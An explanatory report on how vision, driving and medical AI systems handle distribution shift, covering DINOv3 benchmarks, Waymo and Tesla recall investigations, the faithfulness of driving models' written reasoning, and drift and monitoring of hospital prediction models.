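Recent vision models usually start from a network already trained on a huge and varied collection of images. *DINOv3* (2025) presents one with about 7 billion parameters, trained without labels. Its developers left the network unchanged, trained a linear classifier on top of it with ordinary ImageNet photographs, and tested the combination on shifted images. The table compares DINOv3's accuracy with that of its predecessor, DINOv2, and of Perception Encoder, which was trained on images paired with text.

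| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 87.3% | 88.4% | 89.3% |
| A newer set of similar photographs | 79.5% | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| Artistic renditions | 81.1% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Sketches | 65.4% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Deliberately difficult photographs | 81.7% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 66.4% | 79.0% | 80.2% |

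This is a large improvement over the ResNet-50 models in the 2020 underspecification study, which averaged 25.9% accuracy on ObjectNet, although the testing methods may differ. DINOv3's error rate still rises from 11.6% on ordinary photographs to 21.0% on ObjectNet and 28.7% on sketches. Some of the collections contain only part of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the table is better for comparing models than for comparing shifts.

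A model that scores higher on ordinary data doesn't always perform better under strong shifts. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested models as shifts grew stronger. ConvNeXt-Large, trained on ImageNet, fell from 93% to 80%. A large version of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, fell only from 87% to 82%. But an older network design trained the same way as CLIP fell from 81% to 67%, so this training isn't enough by itself to prevent large drops. The size of the drops also varied between types of shift.

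These scores may overstate how well pretrained models handle new conditions. Sketches in a benchmark aren't new to a network that trained on millions of sketches. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that such leakage often compromises tests of pretrained models. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that variety in CLIP's training data was critical to generalization, but CLIP still sometimes failed on certain kinds of image. Adding one kind of image to the training data, such as sketches, didn't always help CLIP recognize classes it had never seen in that form. A hospital with a new type of scanner should therefore test the model on its own images.

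More data doesn't help equally with every shift either. In *CLIMP* (2026), the best model trained on a fairly small set of images and captions averaged 35.2% across five shifted versions of ImageNet. But on one of the five, both new models scored above 48%, while a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data scored 42.3%.

Developers can also lose robustness when they adapt a pretrained model to their own task. *Fine-tuning* continues training on the new task's data, and *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) notes that it can reduce accuracy under shift. One remedy is to average the original weights w₀ and the fine-tuned weights w₁:

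w = (1 − α)w₀ + αw₁

With α = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its old and new values. In earlier work that the 2025 paper cites, this setting gave CLIP a good balance between performance on familiar data and on shifted data. Another option is to leave the pretrained network unchanged and train only added parameters. DINOv3 describes an object detector built this way, with about 100 million trained parameters. It scored 66.4 on images from six kinds of shift, while the best earlier system in the paper's comparison scored 64.0.

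### Adapting while in use

*Test-time adaptation* changes a model while it is operating, usually without giving it the correct answers. A simple version recalculates the average of each feature from recent inputs and subtracts it. Suppose a lesion detector reads 2 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, and half the patients are ill. The average is 1, so the adjusted readings are 1 and −1, and the model flags anything above zero. If a new scanner adds 1 to every reading, the average rises to 2, and subtracting it removes the scanner's effect by returning the readings to 1 and −1.

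Now suppose the scanner stays the same, but the clinic begins to see mostly severe referrals, so 90% of its patients are ill. The average rises to 1.8, and an ill patient's adjusted reading falls from 1 to 0.2. A little noise could now push it below zero, and the model would miss the disease. Without adaptation, the reading would have stayed at 1. The program detects only the rise in the average, which could come from a change in either the scanner or the patients.

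Another version trains the model on its own confident predictions. If fog makes a detector mistake some pedestrians for posts, training on those mistakes may make it more confident in them. Adaptation is safer when correct answers arrive quickly. According to the National Academies, a car can observe the actual paths of nearby vehicles and pedestrians within seconds of predicting them, and use those paths to recalibrate its uncertainty estimates. Hospitals and makers of malware detectors can instead retrain their models on newly labelled cases and test the updated models before using them. A continuously changing model is no longer the one engineers tested, so they would need to keep the tested version and a way to restore it.

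### Does robust training improve explanations?

There is some theoretical reason to think adversarial training could make a model's explanations easier to read. In the linear example, it penalises the total size of the weights, which tends to push the least useful ones to zero, so the gradient map would highlight fewer pixels. Deep networks may not behave the same way, and the comparisons above measured accuracy, not the quality of explanations.

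A model's output can also be robust when its explanation isn't. The earlier model outputs the lesion's strength or the mark's strength, whichever is larger. Changing either strength by 0.02 changes the output by at most 0.02, but it can shift the entire gradient attribution from one to the other.

Robust training helps more directly when it removes a shortcut. If the developer hides the mark by covering the corner of every scan, in training and in use, the model can't rely on it and a faithful explanation won't include it. Researchers could test whether robust training makes explanations themselves more reliable by planting a shortcut that both an ordinary and a robust model still use, then comparing how often people find it from each model's explanations.

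## What happens when driving systems meet unfamiliar conditions?

Much of the public evidence on how driverless cars handle rare conditions comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. When Waymo decides that its software has a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo owns the cars, so it can carry out a recall itself by changing their software or limiting where they drive. A software fault affects every car that runs the software, so one incident can lead to a recall of thousands of vehicles.

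Waymo filed these three recalls in just over six months:

| | School buses | Flooded road | Freeway work zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date filed | December 2025 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| What the cars did | Slowed or stopped, then drove on too early | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | Entered closed lanes at speed |
| First remedy | New software | Limits on where and when cars drive | New software and operational changes |
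| What happened later | Most incidents NHTSA identified came after the fix | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas | More cars entered a work zone in November |

The reports show that the cars failed in these conditions, but not always why. Waymo left the "Description of the cause" field blank in all three reports, though it described a mechanism elsewhere in the school-bus report and two possible mechanisms in the work-zone report.

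### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt.

The software had already detected the water, so a better detector of unusual inputs might not have helped. The problem was how the car responded. Slowing down makes sense for a large puddle but does little good if the car then drives into deep water.

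Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the cars' *operational design domain*, the stated conditions (such as roads, speeds and weather) in which an automated vehicle may operate. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Such a remedy works without a full explanation of the fault, but it loses the company business and depends on predicting where flooding will occur. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. These incidents don't prove that the April limits failed, because the limits applied only to faster roads. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA told Waymo to describe a permanent remedy in an amended report.

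Stopping in unfamiliar conditions isn't always safe. When a blackout in San Francisco turned off traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at junctions and blocked streets. People had to retrieve at least 63 of them, and one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* on the news aggregator HeadTopics.

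### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's work-zone recall followed 13 cases in which its cars entered closed parts of freeways. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

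In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that its software had failed to recognise work zones, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or had done both. These faults can produce the same behaviour but need different repairs.

A toy planner shows why, though Waymo's software is surely more complicated. Suppose the planner multiplies its estimated probability that a lane is closed by a penalty for entering a closed lane. It moves into the lane if the result is lower than the penalty for staying close to another hazard, such as a lorry drifting towards the car.

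| | Recognition fault | Priority fault |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability that the lane is closed | 5% | 95% |
| Penalty for entering a closed lane | 100 | 15 |
| Expected penalty for entering | 5 | 14.25 |
| Penalty for staying near the other hazard | 20 | 20 |
| Action | Enters | Enters |

Better recognition could raise the first car's estimate to 95% and its expected penalty to 95, which would keep it out of the lane. It would not help the second car, which has already recognised the closure and needs a higher penalty for entering closed lanes. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would keep both cars out. But with a hazard of this size nearby, they would also avoid any lane with more than a 2% chance of being closed, so a stray cone might keep them beside a drifting lorry.

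Engineers who can read the planner's numbers can tell the two faults apart immediately. Without that access, they could replay the scene in a simulator with many more cones. The first car would probably recognise the closure and stay out. The second would still enter, because its expected penalty would be only 15 even if it put the probability of a closure at 100%.

Waymo's remedy addressed both possible causes. The new software improved recognition of work zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a work zone. Repairing every suspected fault is reasonable when the evidence doesn't show which one was responsible, and slowing down should reduce the harm from either fault.

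Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all of them had the new software by 29 June. But on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways. It cited three cars that had entered an active work zone near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic. CBS News reported that the DMV said the new incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

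Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the first, which covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. The second followed a collision at a junction, where a car had followed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. This doesn't establish whether the June software repaired one fault and missed the other, or whether the November entries had a new cause.

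### The school-bus fix

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo gave a more specific explanation for its failures around school buses than for those in work zones. Its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

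The feature had caused no such problem before the prediction method changed. A software update can therefore create a distribution shift inside a system, because one component starts sending another new kinds of input. Tests of the feature on the old predictions might not have revealed the fault.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. Its safety board had also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. This is a useful comparison, but the report gives no rates.

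The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. It also reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's documented six. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The NTSB, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

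Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it reduced their rate, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year then passed before the query. If there were 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the following twelve, 60% would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell from 20 to 5. Calculating the actual change requires the number of incidents, their dates, and how often the cars met school buses. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total is hidden in the public filing.

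The query shows that the fix failed to eliminate the problem. Waymo's explanation may have been correct but incomplete, and a second fault may have produced the same behaviour. At least one later case may have involved human error. HeadTopics reports that in January a car stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. If that account is right, a change to the car's priorities would not have prevented the incident.

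### Failures and miles driven

All these failures come from a fleet that drives a great deal, so counts alone are a poor measure of risk. Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Since Waymo is by far the largest robotaxi operator, that share doesn't show that its cars are more dangerous than its competitors'.

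Waymo publishes crash rates per mile. An article on a Tucson news site, *Data*, gives Waymo's figures for Phoenix, where its cars had driven 68.6 million miles by the end of 2025. The crash counts in the last two columns are the rates multiplied by those miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
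| Any injury | 0.58 | 1.98 | About 40 | About 136 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.10 | About 1 | About 7 |

The first row shows a 71% reduction, based on enough crashes that chance is an unlikely explanation. The second row shows an apparent 90% reduction, but that estimate is much less precise. One serious crash where seven were expected is probably not luck, but if the benchmark is right, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 20% to over 99%.

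Waymo also calculated the human benchmark, so the comparison depends on which drivers and roads it chose. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. The falling rate supports part of Waymo's case, but it can't by itself show that the company's cars are safer than human drivers.

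A correct average can hide a high risk in rare conditions. If a fleet has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles on 99.9% of its miles, and 20 per million on the remaining 0.1%, which include floods and work zones, its overall rate is 0.52. The fleet looks almost four times safer than the Phoenix benchmark, even though its risk in the rare conditions is 40 times higher than on the rest of its miles.

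The Phoenix figures also stop at the end of 2025, before the flood and the freeway entries. They include little freeway service because Waymo only began carrying passengers on freeways that year. Adding freeways created another distribution shift, as the cars started encountering ramp closures and traffic cones at higher speeds.

Crash data also leave out dangerous events that don't end in a crash. According to *Data*, NHTSA's crash records contain no Phoenix incidents related to freeway construction, even though Waymo's recall report lists six entries into work zones there. Judging the risk in work zones would require knowing how many the cars passed safely and how often human drivers enter closed lanes, but the recall report includes neither number.

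### When the cameras can't see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras, which glare, fog and dust can obscure. In 2021 Tesla began removing radar from its cars and introduced a *degradation detection* program, which is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

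NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA found that the system had not detected common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. In some of the crashes, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

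A late warning can be nearly useless. If a car is travelling at 105 km/h towards a stationary vehicle, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², she needs about 3.6 seconds' warning to stop in time. With two seconds' warning, she hits the vehicle at about 92 km/h. Evaluations of shift detectors should therefore measure when the detector raises an alarm as well as whether it does.

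Tesla started developing an update to the program in June 2024. Its own analysis found that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. Tesla also described limitations in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting of similar crashes. The count of nine is therefore unreliable, and calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles driven in poor visibility.

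In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The latest published step is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July. NHTSA asked how far the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and which visibility problems it cannot recognise. It also asked for the time between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, and the driver receiving an alert. The answers could show whether the delay comes from recognising fog late, which would require a better detector, or from warning the driver late, which would require a change to the alert.

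### Driving models that write their reasons

Investigators' work would be easier if a car recorded why it chose each action, and some experimental driving models produce such a record. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes in video from several cameras and the car's recent movements. The model produces a *reasoning trace*, a short text such as "slow down because cones close the lane ahead", and a *trajectory*, the car's planned path over about the next six seconds. NVIDIA runs a conventional safety stack in parallel with its driving model. Waymo similarly uses a separate validation layer to check planned paths.

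NVIDIA first trained the model on driving clips labelled with a decision and its visible causes. It then used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generates several answers to the same scene and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score combines a larger language model's grade for the reasoning, a reward for a safe, smooth trajectory close to the one a human driver took, and a reward for consistency between the text and the trajectory.

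To measure consistency, a program translates the trajectory into simple actions, such as braking or turning left, and compares them with the actions in the text. The score is 1 if both the change in speed and the steering match, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the action in the text is to slow down in the current lane, a path that stays in the lane and slows from 25 to 15 metres per second scores 1, while one that stays at 25 scores 0. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning raised consistency by 37%.

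This is useful because a car that announces it will brake and then accelerates is hard to supervise. But the check compares only actions, so it doesn't show whether the stated reason is the real one. "Slow down for the cones" and "slow down for the lorry" would get the same score for the same path. A model that failed to detect the cones could output "keep going because the lane is open", drive straight into a work zone, and still score 1. The separate reasoning grade should penalise that text, but a grader can only judge whether a reason suits the scene, so the grade measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

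Even a correct description of the scene may not cause the action. The part of the model that plans the path receives information from the cameras as well as the text, so it could learn to brake when the vehicles ahead brake, while the text mentions traffic cones. Traffic usually slows near a work zone, so the text and the path would agree in most training scenes. On a freeway at night with cones but no traffic, the car might not brake.

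Suppose a car brakes and the model's written reasoning says it is slowing for traffic cones. Engineers could test that explanation by editing the recorded scene. If removing the cones leaves the planned path unchanged, but removing the brake lights ahead makes the car keep its speed, the explanation gave the wrong reason. Engineers could also keep the images and replace the text with "keep going because the lane is open". If the car still brakes, the path didn't depend on the text in that scene. The original text could still accurately describe how the model responded to the camera images, so engineers need both tests.

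## What happens when medical models meet new patients and hospitals?

A medical model's errors can be harder to notice than a driverless car entering a closed lane. A hospital may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and a model that has become less accurate still produces a plausible number for every patient. Much of the medical evidence therefore comes from researchers who later compared a model's predictions with patients' outcomes.

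Researchers usually measure calibration and *discrimination*, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, which here compares the model's scores for patients with and without the disease. A model can lose its calibration and still rank patients well.

### Early failures at new hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network's AUC was 0.93 on held-out images from those two institutions and 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

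The network may have relied partly on signs of where an image came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH patients, and the researchers showed that a network could identify the institution almost perfectly. A model that gave all Mount Sinai patients one score and all NIH patients a lower one would have an AUC of about 0.86 on the pooled images. Roughly nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and four in five patients without pneumonia came from the NIH. Of all pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the model would therefore rank about 73% correctly and tie on another 25%, which count half.

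*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) shows that models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays looked accurate in ordinary tests but did much worse at new hospitals. Developers had often taken their COVID-19 images and their comparison images from different sources, so the models learned cues such as the text markers at the edge of an X-ray.

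The best-known case outside imaging is a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Some of the gap in AUC may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than different patients.

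### Four systems after installation

In these cases, a model was used at a new hospital or on images from a new source. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) asked whether a model also gets worse if it stays in the same organisation. The study followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after installation. System A predicts which inpatients will need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D uses scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds during the study.

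Kopanitsa measured calibration partly by its slope. To compute it, a statistician converts each predicted probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fits a straight line to the outcomes:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × predicted log-odds

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

| System | AUC before use | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Slope before use | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
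|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (intensive care) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D (scans) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

System A's later intercept was −0.36. If that figure and the slope of 0.71 come from the same fitted line, patients to whom the system gave an 80% risk had an actual risk of about 65%, and those to whom it gave 5% had about 8%. This error could change which patients appear on the list the ward team reviews. The AUC doesn't measure this kind of error because it depends only on the order of the patients' predicted risks, which correcting the error wouldn't change.

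Kopanitsa concludes that calibration drifted before discrimination across the four systems. This is clear for Systems A and B, whose calibration slopes fell well outside their original margins of error in the first six months while their AUCs barely moved. System C changed little on either measure in that period. System D doesn't fit the pattern, because its AUC fell by 0.03 over the same months while its slope was still compatible with 1. A hospital that monitored only calibration might have reacted late to System D's decline.

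He also found that the loss of calibration was clearly associated with the share of missing inputs in all four systems and with data delays in three of them. It was not clearly associated with changes in patients' age, sex and similar characteristics in any system. In models that pooled the systems, the measures of missing and late data accounted for a further 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, and the measures of patient mix for 5% to 7%.

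Late data can make a model's predictions too extreme, even when neither the patients nor the model has changed. Suppose nurses start entering vital signs an hour later than before. A very fast pulse from an hour ago has often slowed since, and a normal one may have sped up, so predictions based on the old readings can be too high or too low.

Missing and late data are useful warnings because a hospital can measure them immediately, while confirmed outcomes took one to three days for System A and two to eight weeks for System C. The comparison with patient mix doesn't show that patient mix is unimportant, because the share of patients with the outcome hardly changed in these systems. In System A, for instance, it stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. Patient mix could matter more at a hospital that merges with another or opens a cancer ward.

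The study also can't separate worsening predictions from the effect of doctors acting on them, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose System A correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of needing intensive care. Doctors see the scores and treat these patients early, which keeps ten of them out of intensive care. Only 20 are then transferred, so the system appears to have overestimated the risk even though its forecast was right. Its AUC would also fall, because some high-risk patients no longer have the outcome. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but did not model it. Systems A and B both prompt staff to act, and both came to overestimate risk at the high end, so some of their apparent decline could be due to staff preventing the outcomes they predicted.

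All four systems belong to one organisation, and Kopanitsa kept their names and makers confidential, so outsiders can't check them. The study is observational, so a change in record-keeping could have separately caused both the missing data and the loss of calibration. Kopanitsa warns against treating the rates of decline as universal.

### Monitoring seven hospitals

In a larger study, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a monitor could detect harmful changes without waiting for outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. From 91 inputs, such as laboratory tests and admission details, their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitor compared the model's outputs for earlier and new patients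 with a two-sample test, so it didn't require data on who had died.

It found no shift when two hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, with a more sensitive version. It did find shifts when another hospital changed how many tests it ran for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and when that hospital changed its use of D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. After these changes, the AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. As in Kopanitsa's study, a change in how staff produced the data worsened the model's performance in a way that a list of new equipment would not have predicted.

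The length of the comparison period also mattered. When Subasri and colleagues treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a single period, the monitor detected no shift. With a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time, it detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave. A short window can detect a brief shift that averaging over a longer period would hide, but it is less sensitive to small changes.

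The monitor also detected a harmful shift when a model trained at community hospitals moved to academic ones, but not the reverse. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUC by about 0.04 at both types of hospital. Community hospitals gained slightly more (0.05) from a model trained only on community hospital data, but increasing the amount of community data made the model worse at academic hospitals. Hospitals buying a model should therefore ask where its training data came from as well as how much there was.

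The researchers then simulated retraining the model on recent patients whenever the monitor detected a shift. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best version used the previous 60 days of data, partly to allow time for outcomes to become available, so retraining still required outcomes even though detecting a shift did not. Longer periods of training made the model lose older patterns.

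The size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper reports that updating the model raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it alone, which is hard to believe. If the updated model had an AUC of 0.85, the unchanged one would have scored 0.41, which is worse than guessing. The figure may be a misprint for something like 0.04, since the paper's gains from better training are 0.04 or 0.05. The researchers also tried many settings for the updates, apparently on the same period they used to report the gain, which would tend to exaggerate it. They tested only on past records and call for prospective trials.

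### When a hospital repairs the wrong shift

A hospital can't decide what to do from an alarm that signals only that something has changed. In the earlier example of a clinic where 20% of patients are ill and the model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the wrong repair can make calibration worse.

The model normally flags 26% of patients, but one month it flags 34%. The disease may have become more common. If 30% of patients are now ill, the 34% consists of 27% who are ill and 7% who are healthy. Alternatively, a new scanner may be making some healthy tissue look suspicious. If 20% of patients are still ill but specificity has fallen to 80%, the 34% consists of 18% who are ill and 16% who are healthy.

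| | More disease | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the model flags | 34% | 34% |
| Stated probability of disease before any repair | 69% | 69% |
| Stated probability after correcting for label shift | 79% | 79% |
| Actual share of flagged patients who are ill | 79% | 53% |

A program that assumes label shift will estimate from the 34% that prevalence has risen to 30%, and will use Bayes' rule to raise the stated probability from 69% to 79%. The new probability is correct if the disease has become more common. If the hospital has a new scanner instead, the adjustment increases the error from 16 percentage points to 26.

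The model's yes-or-no answers aren't enough to tell the two causes apart, but the images might be. A new scanner changes how healthy patients' scans look, whereas a rise in prevalence only changes the proportion of scans that come from patients with the disease. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a method for distinguishing such shifts. With 500 test images, it correctly identified changes in prevalence 85% of the time on average and changes in how hospitals acquired the images 89% of the time. With 1,000 images, it identified changes in prevalence 95% of the time. These results are good, but a small clinic could take months to collect 1,000 scans.

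Roschewitz and colleagues trained models for diabetic eye disease on one public image dataset and tested them on two others, which differed in scanner, disease prevalence and patient population. Correcting for prevalence addresses only part of such a mixed shift.

Researchers often skip recalibration. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reviewed 53 studies that used the same medical image collections as its own experiments, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibrating a model. It adds that a decision threshold tuned at one prevalence may not suit another. If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should act whenever the probability of a tumour exceeds 10%. A score threshold that matched a true risk of 10% in a specialist clinic would correspond to a much lower risk in a screening programme, where tumours are rarer.

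### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

Retraining a diagnostic model changes the product that a regulator assessed. In the United States, makers traditionally had to submit significant changes to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for review before releasing them. A December 2022 law lets makers ask the FDA to authorise certain changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*.

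The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. In a plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

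For example, the maker of hospital A's scan-reading model could plan to retrain it whenever a customer buys a new type of scanner. The plan might allow a release only if sensitivity and specificity both stay above 90% on test images from several hospitals. But if all of those hospitals send their sickest patients to a scanner that prints a mark on its images, an updated model could learn to use the mark and still pass.

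A plan works best for changes that the maker can foresee, such as new equipment. Automatic updates like those in the Toronto study are harder to assess in advance. The maker can specify what triggers an update, how much data it uses and what tests it must pass, but cannot know what the new data will contain. Subasri and colleagues list forgetting, overfitting and feedback loops among the risks of continual updating. The feedback in Kopanitsa's study is a concern because if doctors prevent bad outcomes among patients the model ranks as high-risk, a model retrained on those outcomes may learn that such patients are low-risk.

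### Do explanations help doctors catch a model's mistakes?

Until a hospital detects and repairs a fault in a model, its doctors may be the only check on a wrong prediction. An explanation could help them notice that the model relied on something irrelevant. To test this, researchers need to compare doctors who see a prediction and an explanation with doctors who see only the prediction. A comparison with doctors who have no AI can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

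In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately given a systematic bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps, an attribution method that had already shown weaknesses in the experiments with planted shortcuts. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed with AI.

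| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Sound model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Sound model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement. The margin of error ranges from a small harm to a benefit of about seven points. The heat maps may have helped somewhat, but they didn't protect most clinicians from the biased model.

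Explanations in medical terms might work better. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested a model that names the features dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and outlines them on the image. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 skin lesions with the model's predictions, then the same lesions at least two weeks later with both predictions and explanations. Their average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

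That gain is less than half a lesion per dermatologist. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Among the 25 who took part on site, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not statistically significant. The explanations always came second, so practice could account for part of the overall improvement. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, but a dermatologist can get better at the task without remembering any of the lesions. A group that saw plain predictions twice would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

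The trial also provides little evidence about new conditions. The explainable model's balanced accuracy fell from 86.5% on familiar data to 76.9% on images from a clinic absent from its training data. An ordinary network's fell from 83.6% to 77.1%, so the explainable model's advantage disappeared at the new clinic. The dermatologists saw only images from the familiar data, so the trial didn't test whether the explanations would have helped them spot the extra errors at the new clinic, which is the more important question for safety.

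In a trial with 35 neurosurgeons, adding explanations to the model's predictions gave no significant further benefit, although a trial this small could easily miss a benefit of two or three points. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and called the evidence "methodologically fragile". In several studies, explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts were associated with better decisions as well as better opinions of the system. Heat maps more often improved only the opinions.

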